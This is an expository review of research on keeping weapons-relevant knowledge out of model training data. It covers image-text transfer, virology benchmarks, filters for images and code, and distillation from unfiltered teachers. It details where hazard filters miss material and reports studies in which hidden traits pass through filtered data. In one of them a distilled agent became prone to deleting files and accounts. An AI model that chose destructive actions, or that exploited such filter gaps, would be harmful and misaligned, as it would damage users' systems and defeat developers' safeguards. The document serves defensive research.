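Wen and colleagues created 100 fictional people, each with 100 photographs and 100 written descriptions for training. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to name each person from either the photographs or the descriptions, then tested it on a new photograph and a new description of each person. The scores below come from runs that also taught the model a favourite number for each person.

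| The model learned the names from | Accuracy on new descriptions | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 100% | 35–36% |
| Photographs | 62–68% | 100% |

Guessing among the 100 names would score about 1%, so a good deal of knowledge carried over in both directions. More carried over from pictures to text, which is the direction that matters for a text filter. Larger models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, were more accurate on both kinds of input, but the proportion of knowledge that carried over hardly changed.

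Wen and colleagues also found that a model could combine a face it had learned from pictures with a fact it had learned from text. They taught it to name people from photographs and, separately, taught it in text which number belonged to which name. When they showed it a new photograph and asked for the number, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 27% when they described the person in words instead. A model that had learned the names from descriptions scored only 11% on new descriptions. A labelled picture can therefore let a model retrieve facts it learned from text elsewhere, though this experiment tested only one easy link.

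Unified models did much worse at the opposite task, describing in words what they could draw. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked both against a list of requirements for each poster, such as which object a character should be holding. The descriptions failed 45% of the requirements and the drawings about 6%. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details, although the prompt told the model to prioritize accuracy over completeness.

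Aerni and colleagues repeated the test on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which they trained to draw portraits of 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories about three times as often as they chose them in multiple-choice questions, where they scored little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had changed only the language-model part of each network, so the parameters that generate text held information that the models couldn't give in text answers.

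They then gave made-up names to shapes, colours, patterns and positions. Janus-Pro put shapes in the right position in about 97% of its drawings. When asked in words which position a made-up name referred to, it was right less often than the 25% expected from guessing.

These results are less contradictory than they look because the studies tested opposite directions. Wen and colleagues trained a model to go from a picture to a name, then gave it a description and asked for the name. Aerni and colleagues trained models to go from a name to a picture, then asked them to describe the picture from the name. Language models often fail to reverse what they have learned, and Aerni and colleagues suggest a similar cause here, since training data is more likely to contain a film's title next to its poster than next to a written description of the poster. A model trained on labelled photographs can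 probably name a problem that a user describes in words, but may be unable to describe from memory what the problem looks like.

An earlier paper, *Generative Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024), found some ability of the second kind. Its model memorised pictures under identification numbers. After further training on the task, it could describe a picture from its number alone and answer some questions about it, but not in much detail.

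None of these experiments tested a technique, such as pipetting. All but the film-poster test also taught the pictures through fine-tuning, which is an imperfect guide to pretraining, as it was for facts in other languages. In pretraining, a model is also trained on many related pictures and texts, which may help knowledge carry over between the two. When Wen and colleagues added captioned pictures of other fictional people to the training data, more knowledge carried over, but captioned photographs of everyday scenes didn't have this effect. Adding machine-written captions to scientific figures may therefore make it easier for a model to state what the figures show.

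### Removing what a model learned from pictures

Unlearning also works badly when it uses a different kind of data from the original training. Wen and colleagues trained their models further on wrong names, using either photographs or descriptions, and measured how often the models still gave the original names. If a model had learned the names from photographs, unlearning with descriptions mostly reduced its accuracy on descriptions and left its accuracy on photographs nearly intact. Unlearning with the same kind of data that had taught the names reduced accuracy on both about equally.

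Wen and colleagues chose to use wrong names because the standard method, which pushes the model away from the unwanted data, badly damaged its general performance. Their results may not apply to the methods that researchers use on WMDP. Still, a developer who finds that a text filter missed hazardous figures shouldn't expect text-based unlearning to remove what the model learned from them.

Refusal training can have a similar gap. Aerni and colleagues taught Janus-Pro to associate pictures of feet with a rare phrase, then trained it in text to refuse requests for such pictures. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words and 24% of those that used the rare phrase, though results varied widely between training runs. It could still draw feet when the researchers forced it to start generating a picture.

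### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test that includes laboratory images is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology experiments and leave out overtly hazardous material. Many come with an image from a realistic laboratory situation. Organisers including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the questions with 57 virologists.

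According to eWeek, experts with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test in 2025, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which beat every expert, as only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June.

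These scores don't show where the knowledge came from. To answer an image question, a model has to recognise what the picture shows and know what follows from it. It might have learned to recognise the subject from captioned photographs and learned the rest from written protocols, much as the Gemma model linked a face to a number.

The image questions are probably not much harder for people than the text-only ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a version of the test with 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. It reports that experts scored 21.1% on the rest, almost the same as their average on the whole test. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a model built for programming scored roughly as well as experts on 101 text-only questions.

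So models can learn enough practical troubleshooting, probably from text, to match experts on such questions. This weakens the claim that practical skill exists mainly in pictures. But the test can include only knowledge that its writers could turn into questions with definite answers, so it probably leaves out the most tacit skills, and it is weak evidence of manual skill.

A text-only score is a fair measure of a model that can't process images. For a model that can, leaving out the image questions drops most of the test, including the questions most likely to reveal what a text filter missed. A developer could learn more by asking a filtered model each image question twice, once with the picture and once with an expert's written description of it. If the model did much better with the picture, it probably learned something from training images that it couldn't use when given only the description.

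### Filtering pictures for an image generator

Developers of image generators were filtering pictures before most laboratories filtered text for weapons-relevant science. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company first removed graphic violence and sexual content, using classifiers that judged the pictures and ignored the captions.

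OpenAI started with a written specification and a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. To reduce the classifiers' false alarms, it then had people label pictures flagged at a very low threshold. To find pictures the classifiers were missing, it trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which known examples they tended to miss. It searched the whole collection for pictures that looked similar to those examples and had people label the results.

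OpenAI set the final thresholds to favour recall over precision, reasoning that it could teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the images they removed did not break any rules. An earlier generator generally produced less graphic and explicit content when OpenAI trained it on filtered data than on unfiltered data. OpenAI did not publish a figure for how much remained.

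The filters also changed how the model depicted people. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. OpenAI found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. It suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the classifiers were also biased.

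OpenAI corrected this by giving more weight to pictures of the kinds that the filter had thinned out. It trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each. If p is the probability that the picture came from the unfiltered one, its weight in training is

weight = p / (1 − p)

A picture with p = 0.8 therefore counts four times. The changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. OpenAI made the filters less selective for the next model. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

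An automatic check can fail by measuring the wrong thing. The loosely organised volunteer group behind LAION-400M, an open dataset of captioned pictures, relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. *Crawl the Web, Absorb the Bias*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, describes an audit in which CLIP gave a passing score to a portrait of a female astronaut with a demeaning caption that called her a "smiling housewife". This kind of check would not stop hazardous diagrams either, since an accurate caption should match its diagram very well.

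### From visible content to hazardous knowledge

OpenAI's method depended on labellers who could recognise violence or nudity at sight, but hazardous knowledge is harder to recognise. A drawing of ordinary glassware can be harmless in one paper and part of a forbidden procedure in another, so an expert may need the caption and the surrounding page to tell whether it is hazardous. A hazard classifier would need the same context, so copying a picture-only classifier would not be enough.

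Searching for lookalike images should help with photographs of similar equipment. It will help less with diagrams, since two drawings of the same process can look completely different and two unrelated flow charts can look nearly the same. It is most useful for finding copies of an image. To remove duplicates, OpenAI grouped its images by similarity and compared only those in the same group. One round of grouping found 85% of the duplicate pairs in a test sample, and five rounds found 97%. After an expert labels one hazardous figure, a search like this could find nearly every copy for removal, including copies with misleading captions or none.

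OpenAI's check for side effects would also work well for filters that target hazardous knowledge. A developer could compare how often harmless words such as "microscope", "vaccine" or "nurse" appear in captions before and after filtering. This kind of comparison took OpenAI only a few minutes on its whole collection.

Reweighting is riskier when the filter targets hazardous knowledge. Suppose a filter catches 80% of the hazardous diagrams and the weighting classifier recognises such diagrams as a group. Each remaining diagram would get nearly five times its original weight, so the group would have almost as much total weight as before filtering. OpenAI kept its weighting classifier weak so that it would not reproduce the filter's decisions, but this doesn't guarantee that missed pictures keep a low weight. A hazard filter's developer could apply the extra weight only to pictures that experts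 or a second classifier have judged harmless.

Another option is to have a vision-language model describe each picture and run the existing text filters (the blocklist and classifier) on the descriptions. This would allow the developer to check pictures that have no useful caption. It works only if the describing model can recognise the subject. A model trained on filtered data might describe a specialised instrument as "glassware on a bench", and the filters would let the picture through. The developer therefore needs a describing model that can already recognise hazardous subjects, and has to keep both the flagged descriptions and their pictures out of the training data.

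## Code, notebooks and structured scientific data

A text filter can read a program or a data file, but not a photograph. However, the filters described so far learned to recognise hazardous writing from prose, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on a mixture with no source-code corpus. The closest thing in it was a set of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, which supplied 2.8% of the mid-training tokens. Software for attacking computers is a separate problem from the one here, which is that a model could learn biology or chemistry from scientific code and data.

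### What the files contain

Source code usually includes some ordinary language, such as comments, which the computer ignores, and docstrings, which describe what a function does. For example, a harmless program might estimate kidney function from a patient's age and weight. Its docstring may include the formula's name and the cases where doctors shouldn't use it, while the code contains the constants and the order of the calculation. A model could learn much the same from this program as from a textbook paragraph.

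A notebook is a file that combines explanation, code and the code's output. Many notebooks resemble short scientific reports, so a model can learn from them both how to do an analysis and its results.

Tables and the text formats that programs use to exchange data, such as JSON and XML, store facts in labelled fields. A record with a drug's name, usual dose and half-life contains the same facts as a sentence stating them. Without the labels, a model can learn much less, but it can sometimes still learn something. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and the models could often write down its definition.

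Chemists also write molecules as strings of characters, such as CCO for ethanol in the widely used SMILES notation. A model can link such a string to a substance if the substance's name appears beside it, as in many databases. Some laboratories write their protocols as programs or records for a robot, with each volume and waiting time in its own field. Protocols in prose usually contain the same details in a less regular form.

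None of the filtering studies described here compared how much a model learns from the same facts in prose, code and tables.

### From discarding code to collecting it

Builders of early web corpora tried to remove code. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a large corpus of English web pages. Its creators removed every page that contained a curly bracket, because the character appears in many programming languages but not in natural text. That rule would also have removed pages with JSON records or LaTeX formulas. They also dropped lines with fewer than three words and pages with fewer than five sentences, which would have removed most tables of numbers.

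As recently as 2025, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini) tested C4's rules for rejecting whole pages on a Portuguese web corpus. The rules removed about 43% of the documents, compared with about 20% for another common set of rules. The 43% covers all the page-rejection rules together, so it doesn't show how many pages the bracket rule removed.

Developers now want code in their training data because so many people use language models for programming. They collect it separately, mostly from the hosting site GitHub, and process it with its own rules because, according to *OpenCoder* (2024), the criteria for good code "differ significantly" from those for natural language. One of the newest collections is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, published in 2026. According to Hugging Face, the version meant for training contains about 4.9 trillion tokens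 from 173 million repositories (project folders). The previous version had about 550 billion tokens.

To build it, Hugging Face detected each file's programming language and licence, dropped files whose licences restrict reuse, and kept one file from each group of near-identical files. It also dropped files that had too few letters or showed signs of being generated by another program, and limited JSON and similar data files to 512 lines. It then replaced names, passwords and email addresses with placeholders. In *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, one set of similar code rules marked 41.5% of the data for removal.

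Hugging Face processed notebooks separately, removing the results and embedded images but keeping the explanations and code. The full version of the collection retains the results, so a developer who filtered the training version and later switched to the full one would need to filter the notebooks again.

### What the corpora are checked for

Most of these rules test whether a file is well made or legally usable, whatever its subject. A few code corpora are also filtered by content. *Granite Code Models* (2024) compiled a list of hateful, abusive and profane words, counted them in each file, including its comments, and removed files above a threshold chosen partly by inspecting code files by hand. This method is close to the two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance* and shows that running a blocklist over code is practical.

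Some projects screen their code for malicious software. The Granite developers used a virus scanner, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists malware removal among its steps. BigCode removed some flagged files from one release of an earlier collection, *The Stack*, and described the list of those files as "not exhaustive". Hugging Face warns that the latest version of *The Stack* may contain malicious code. But malware scanners aren't designed to flag a notebook about pathogens, because running it doesn't damage the computer.

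*aiXcoder-7B* (2024) mentions removing "texts involving sensitive topics", but the tool it then describes finds personal data. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) applied code-quality rules to the program files in The Stack v2, but extracted the readable text from that collection's web pages and ran it through its standard text filters, which include one for toxicity. A sentence could therefore be screened for toxicity on a web page but only for code quality in a program's comments.

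*UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that checks data files only lightly. After an initial screening, most program files must pass several tests, including ones for compressed code and too many digits, while data and configuration files need only contain at least ten characters and one line.

None of the steps described above screens for weapons-relevant science. Companies that build closed models may filter their code for it without publishing the details. But a developer who adds one of these open corpora without screening it, assuming somebody already has, will catch none of the hazardous material in it.

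### Why a filter built for prose may misjudge these files

A blocklist matches exact words and phrases, but programmers often join or shorten words. A search for "blood pressure" would miss bloodPressure, blood_pressure and bp unless a comment spelled out the phrase. Splitting names at capital letters and underscores before searching recovers the first two. The abbreviation is harder, because bp could also mean "breakpoint" or "base pair".

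Code has long runs of brackets and variable names, and few of the full sentences from which a classifier trained on prose learned to recognise a subject. Quality filters have a similar problem. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) merged 15 billion tokens of mixed code and explanation with 105 billion tokens of ordinary text, then used a small language model trained on English web pages to screen everything and discard documents with very high or very low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A model trained on web pages will probably predict even good code badly.

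However, quality filters tend to discard code they can't classify because it looks unlike their good examples, while hazard filters tend to keep it because they discard only what they recognise as hazardous.

Many files also make sense only alongside others. One file in a project may contain twenty numbers, a second may name them, and a third may explain what the program does. A filter that judges each file alone could pass all three. Hugging Face groups the files in its training version by repository, so a developer could check a project's description first and, if it is suspicious, examine the other files more strictly.

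Biology and computing also share vocabulary, such as "virus", "host", "infection", "vector", "library" and "mutation", and programmers call the sections of a notebook "cells". A classifier that relies on such words will remove harmless software. That may be why the *Deep Ignorance* filter mistakenly removed a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

O'Brien and colleagues did train their classifier against this mistake. Because its target was biology, they labelled papers about offensive cybersecurity as harmless. This could cause the opposite error. If nearly all the training documents containing code were harmless, the classifier may have learned to treat code itself as a sign of harmlessness, and would then score a program containing hazardous biology too low. The training set included no examples designed to prevent this.

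### Classifiers and changes of format

O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten papers to the *Deep Ignorance* classifier's training data to prepare the classifier for other formats. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to turn the 15,231 hazard-related papers in the training set into about 45,800 articles, lecture transcripts and exams. They also added 18,575 rewrites of general biology papers and never put versions of the same paper in both the training and the test data. They present the rewriting as a precaution, not as a measured improvement.

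The classifier could have learned to treat the small model's writing style as a sign of hazard, because about 71% of the rewritten training documents were hazard-related, compared with 21% of the original papers. The test data had a milder version of the same imbalance, so a good test score would not rule this out. Adding equal numbers of hazardous and harmless rewrites would remove the cue.

All three rewritten formats are also continuous prose. A lecture transcript is much closer to a journal paper than a program or a JSON record is, so even if the rewriting worked well, it is weak evidence about code. Chen and colleagues found that scores on model-written documents did not predict how well a filter worked on real data, which is another reason for caution.

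The best evidence that classifiers can work on code comes from Tu and colleagues, who wanted to find files containing algorithms. For each of 11 programming languages, they had a language model sort 50,000 files into seven roles, such as web services, data analysis and tests. They then trained a small classifier to predict a file's role from its embedding, and used it on the whole corpus only if it agreed with the language model on at least 89% of held-out files.

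Only 3.7% of the Python files were mainly about algorithms, but files with other roles can contain algorithms too. Tu and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier for each language, using the embedding and a numerical summary of the file's path in its repository. They argue that keyword rules alone miss computational logic that doesn't contain the keywords. After further training on 10 billion tokens of selected code, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.8 points higher on EvalPlus, a test of writing programs, than it did after training on the same amount of unselected code.

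So a classifier can recognise what a program does if its developer trains it on programs, one language at a time. Using the method to filter hazards would take two changes. Tu and colleagues set their thresholds to favour precision, because losing some good files matters little when there are billions, but a hazard filter needs high recall. It would also need a different way of choosing training files, because hazardous files are much rarer than files containing algorithms, and 50,000 chosen at random might include none.

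None of the studies described here measured a hazard classifier's recall on code, notebooks, tables or molecular notation.

### Whether the files matter without the prose

All this matters less if code and data teach little that is hazardous without the papers that explain them. That is plausible for bare numbers and unlabelled strings, and a filter that removes the papers makes such files even harder to interpret. Many data files also never reach a training corpus. Tu and colleagues removed about 472 million JSON and XML files, out of roughly 718 million that passed their first checks. Hugging Face listed 43.9 billion files but left out the content of 28.3 billion, including binary files, very large files and many in specialised data formats.

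The argument is much weaker for notebooks and well-documented programs, which include their own explanations. Comments are short, but models can learn from short passages, as GPT-2 did from stray French passages. The token filter in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* could in principle remove a hazardous comment and leave the program around it. Loss masking suits code better than the paper's other method, which replaces tokens with placeholders and would break a program if applied to the code itself. Rathi and Radford trained and tested on ordinary text, so it is unknown how well either method works on code.

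Developers can also add the missing explanation themselves. In the last stage of their pipeline, Tu and colleagues used a model to turn selected programs into exercises, each with a written task, an analysis, a solution and tests, producing about 150 billion tokens. They chose programs based on the algorithms in them, but applying the same technique to scientific code would produce prose about the science.

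Even a low rate of hazardous content could matter, because code corpora are large. Suppose 0.001% of the tokens in the training version of The Stack v3 are hazardous, a tenth of the invented rate used earlier for web pages. A developer who used all of it without a hazard filter would train on 49 million hazardous tokens. A filter with 98% recall would miss about 9 million in Olmo 3's web pages. The two amounts would be equal if about two in every million code tokens were hazardous.

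Random sampling is a poor way to estimate the share of files that are hazardous. If a sample of n files contains no hazardous ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a share of 0.001% would take 300,000 clean files, far too many for experts to read. It would take less expert time to pick out scientific and data-analysis files with a role classifier like Tu and colleagues', then have experts label a sample of those.

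Measuring recall is easier, because it can be done with a harmless proxy such as medicine. A researcher could collect real medical notebooks, programs and data files from public repositories, have doctors label them, and run a medical filter trained on prose over them. Converting labelled medical papers into the same formats, and filtering both versions, would show how much of any fall in recall comes from the format. If recall falls, the first remedy to try is adding notebooks, commented programs and records to the classifier's training examples, as O'Brien and colleagues did with lectures and exams.

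## Outputs of models trained on unfiltered data

A developer who filters web pages, scans, pictures and programs well can still reintroduce hazardous material by training on text that another model wrote. Tu and colleagues had a model turn programs into exercises, and developers now use models similarly to answer questions, reword web pages and write entire corpora. The model that writes the text was often trained on data that nobody had screened for hazards, so it may have learned things that the developer is trying to keep out of the new model.

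### Four routes from teacher to student

At every position in a text, a language model gives a probability to each token that could come next. In probability matching, the original form of distillation, the student trains to reproduce those probabilities, whichever token the text contains. If the teacher gives token k a probability of q(k) and the student gives it p(k), the student's loss at that position is

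loss = −Σ q(k) log p(k)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, describes a resurgence of this approach. He names Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with newer versions of it. In one of these, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

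A simpler method is to have the teacher answer a set of prompts and train the student on the answers like any other text. Lambert says that generated answers have largely replaced human ones in instruction data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, and that developers of open models commonly take them from closed commercial models. Stanford's Alpaca dataset had about 10 million tokens in 2023, and OpenThoughts 3 had on the order of 10 billion in 2025.

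Rewriting web pages produces far more text than that. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them reworded web text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens in total. *BeyondWeb* (2025) lists xAI and the makers of Kimi among the organisations that have spent heavily on reworded text.

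Model outputs also enter training data without the developer choosing to include them, because people post model-written articles, forum answers and code on the web, and crawlers collect them with everything else. Their share of a recent crawl is uncertain because detectors of model-written text make many mistakes. Pages collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 should contain very little. Model-written text from the web goes through the developer's main web filter, whereas generated answers and rewritten pages often join the training data after that filter has run.

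### Facts that the generated text states

Suppose a developer removes medical pages from a corpus, then asks a teacher model trained on unfiltered data a million general science questions and trains a student model on the answers. Some of the answers will explain how a drug works, and the student will learn this as it would from a web page. This is open transfer, in which the fact appears in the generated text, so a filter could catch it. In hidden transfer, the student picks up something from the teacher through text that never mentions it.

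Open transfer happens through ordinary training on text. How much of it occurs depends on where the facts come from. *BeyondWeb* distinguishes between prompting a large model to write from its own knowledge and having a small model reword existing pages. Any hazardous facts come from the large model in the first case and mostly from the pages in the second, although the small model may add details of its own.

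When a model rewords web pages for use as training data, the effectiveness of a hazard filter depends largely on when it runs. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model reworded pages sampled from unfiltered Common Crawl data. The study was about how well synthetic data works, not about hazards. But a production pipeline that reworded unfiltered pages and then applied its hazard filter only to the originals would keep reworded versions of the pages the filter removed.

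Filtering before rewriting avoids this, but any page that the filter misses may then appear in several versions. Suppose that 0.01% of the source tokens for Trinity's 6.5 trillion reworded tokens were hazardous (an invented rate, as before) and that rewording preserved the share. Without a filter, the reworded text would contain 650 million hazardous tokens. Filtering the source text first with 98% recall would reduce that to 13 million. Many of these would restate the same few missed pages. A model learns less from restatements than from new pages, but it probably learns more from them than from exact copies, because developers reword pages to make them easier to learn from.

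A second filtering pass after rewriting would catch details that the rewriter added, but it may have lower recall than the first. A rewriter that turns a technical paper into short questions and answers in plain language replaces some of the rare terms on a blocklist and spreads the rest across the pieces, so many pieces will contain fewer than two blocklisted terms. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier is better suited to this text because its training data included rewritten papers. Developers can also use a filter that needs more compute per token on generated answers than on a web crawl, since ten billion tokens is about 0.2% of the size of Olmo 3's web data.

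Synthetic data could even help keep hazardous knowledge out of models. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus for the whole of training that models wrote entirely from chosen "seed" material. One model trained on it declined to answer questions about 67% of the people, places and other entities that the seeds did not cover, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Declining to answer does not prove ignorance, but the result suggests that the choice of seeds can limit what a model knows. Experts could screen a small set of seeds much more thoroughly than a web crawl.

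### Facts that appear only in the probabilities

A student model trained to match a teacher model's probabilities can learn a fact that the text leaves out. For example, in the sentence "The capital of Australia is a pleasant place to spend a weekend", the teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.1 after "is". Matching those probabilities teaches the student the name of the capital, whereas training on the sentence alone would only teach it to predict "a". A filter that checks the sentence would find nothing to remove, because the sentence doesn't name the capital.

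Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) closed this gap in their experiments for *Beyond Owls*. They took the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, deleted any that their text filter would have removed, and rescaled the probabilities of the rest. A developer could do the same with a blocklist, but it would work less well for technical terms, because many consist of several tokens that are harmless on their own.

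### Knowledge that the teacher does not express

Some teacher models retain knowledge of a subject that their developer has suppressed through unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this knowledge reaches a student model.

They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and a 300-million-parameter model on English text mixed with arithmetic using all four operations. They then used three unlearning methods, including the one Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, to suppress Korean in the first model and multiplication and division in the second. They needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

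One method trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over the vocabulary whenever it processes unwanted text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, but on English only from 4.9 to 5.0. In an arithmetic model, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

The researchers then used each suppressed model as a teacher. They trained a new model of the same size, from random parameters, to match the teacher's probabilities on the original unlabelled mixture. To measure how much of the unwanted skill remained, they fine-tuned teachers and students for 500 steps on Korean or on multiplication and division. They tried ten learning rates and always reported the one that worked best for the attacker.

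The teachers relearned the skill quickly and the students much more slowly. Some students took nearly as long as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The weakest result came from the WMDP method in arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and had lost more of its ability to add and subtract. Even in that case, the student relearned more slowly than its teacher.

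Knowledge that remains in the teacher's parameters but doesn't affect its predictions seems not to reach a fresh student. The students processed Korean text throughout distillation but learned little from it, because they were trained to match the teacher's uninformative predictions rather than to predict the text itself.

A teacher model can behave well and still be unsafe to distill from. A model trained to refuse medical questions will decline a direct one, but if the distillation text includes a page from a medical textbook, it will probably still predict the next word well. Its probabilities then reflect knowledge that is missing from its answers. The teachers in Lee and colleagues' experiment predicted Korean badly even when given Korean text, which is a much stronger kind of suppression.

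Training a student to imitate a clean teacher mostly hides any unwanted knowledge the student already has. In another experiment, the researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate a model that had never trained on Korean, until the two gave almost identical outputs. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the model it imitated learned it. A randomly initialised student that imitated the same model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did.

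Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting parameters were

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the original). More damage made relearning slower and repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60–80% of the compute. On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, it also slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%. The researchers blame the small amount of distillation data, which was only 0.015% of the size of the original corpus.

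A developer with an unfiltered teacher could therefore apply unlearning before distillation. There is little evidence that this works for hazardous knowledge, though. Korean is easy to tell apart from English and made up half the corpus. Weapons-relevant biology is scattered through ordinary biology and makes up a tiny share, so suppressing it in the teacher will be harder and less complete.

### Preferences that pass through numbers

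In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure. A researcher gives a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. The teacher then responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. The researcher fine-tunes a student model on these responses. When asked about animals, the student often shows the same preference as the teacher, although its training data contains only numbers.

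The original effect depended on the models sharing a base model. Dubiński and colleagues note that a liking for owls passed between such models but not, for example, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This condition now looks less strict, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites 2026 work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

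The signal appears to be small. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that it is mostly in a few "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect. Related work has found that a teacher's instruction acts much like a single vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a vector in nearly the same direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that a small random subset of the model's embedding coordinates could carry much of a preference, and that using more than about 500 of them hardly helped.

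### An agent that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in AI agents, which act through software tools. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 150 tasks where deleting a file or an account was the right choice. This teacher model wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. They threw out every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest.

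The student was tested on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the training format. A control teacher had learned the same tasks with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one, and its student was destructive in 6.9% of trials. In a longer test where the agent's commands took effect, 33.9% of the biased student's episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control student and 6.4% for the original model.

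The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the same experiment gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When the student was a Qwen model, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs ended below the starting figure.

The keyword filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. A language model then checked the surviving plans for any hint of destruction and removed just one, and the students remained as biased as before. Dang and colleagues suggest that the selection of surviving tasks may itself carry a signal, which nobody could find by checking plans one at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in larger models, where the filters kept most of the data.

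### Generated text compared with probabilities

Several studies published in October 2026 examined what else can pass in this way. Dubiński and colleagues wanted a skill that the student could not already have. They built a small neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four input numbers into four output numbers. They then fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples until it could predict the outputs. On new inputs, its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.92).

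The teacher then continued 250,000 lists of words and answered 10,000 ordinary requests, and the researchers removed any text that contained digits or words from the task. A student with the same base model, trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the remaining text, reached an R² of 0.38. This was higher than the 0.27 reached by a linear formula fitted to the task, so the student had learned some of the network's more complicated behaviour. A student trained only on the generated text, without the probabilities, scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers.

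Training on a teacher model's text strengthened a skill that the student model already had in weak form. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated requests, the student counted letters correctly 44.1% of the time, up from 27.3%. Training a different set of the student's parameters raised this to 59.8%.

Tang and Yen (2026) used more realistic training data in *Imprinting*. They made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people for a business goal. Both versions answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. They then trained smaller models on one version's answers and gave them management decisions to make. A 7-billion-parameter model avoided harm in 58.7% of decisions when trained on the more cautious version's answers and in 31.0% when trained on the other's.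 The pattern also appeared in smaller models from two other companies' model families, but it was weaker and less consistent when the training answers came from a Mistral model.

Having a third model reword the answers did not remove the difference. Ignoring the divergence tokens, which made up about 2% of all positions, reduced the difference by 29% in one student and by 59% in another. A smaller difference remained even when the students wrote the text themselves and the teachers only scored it.

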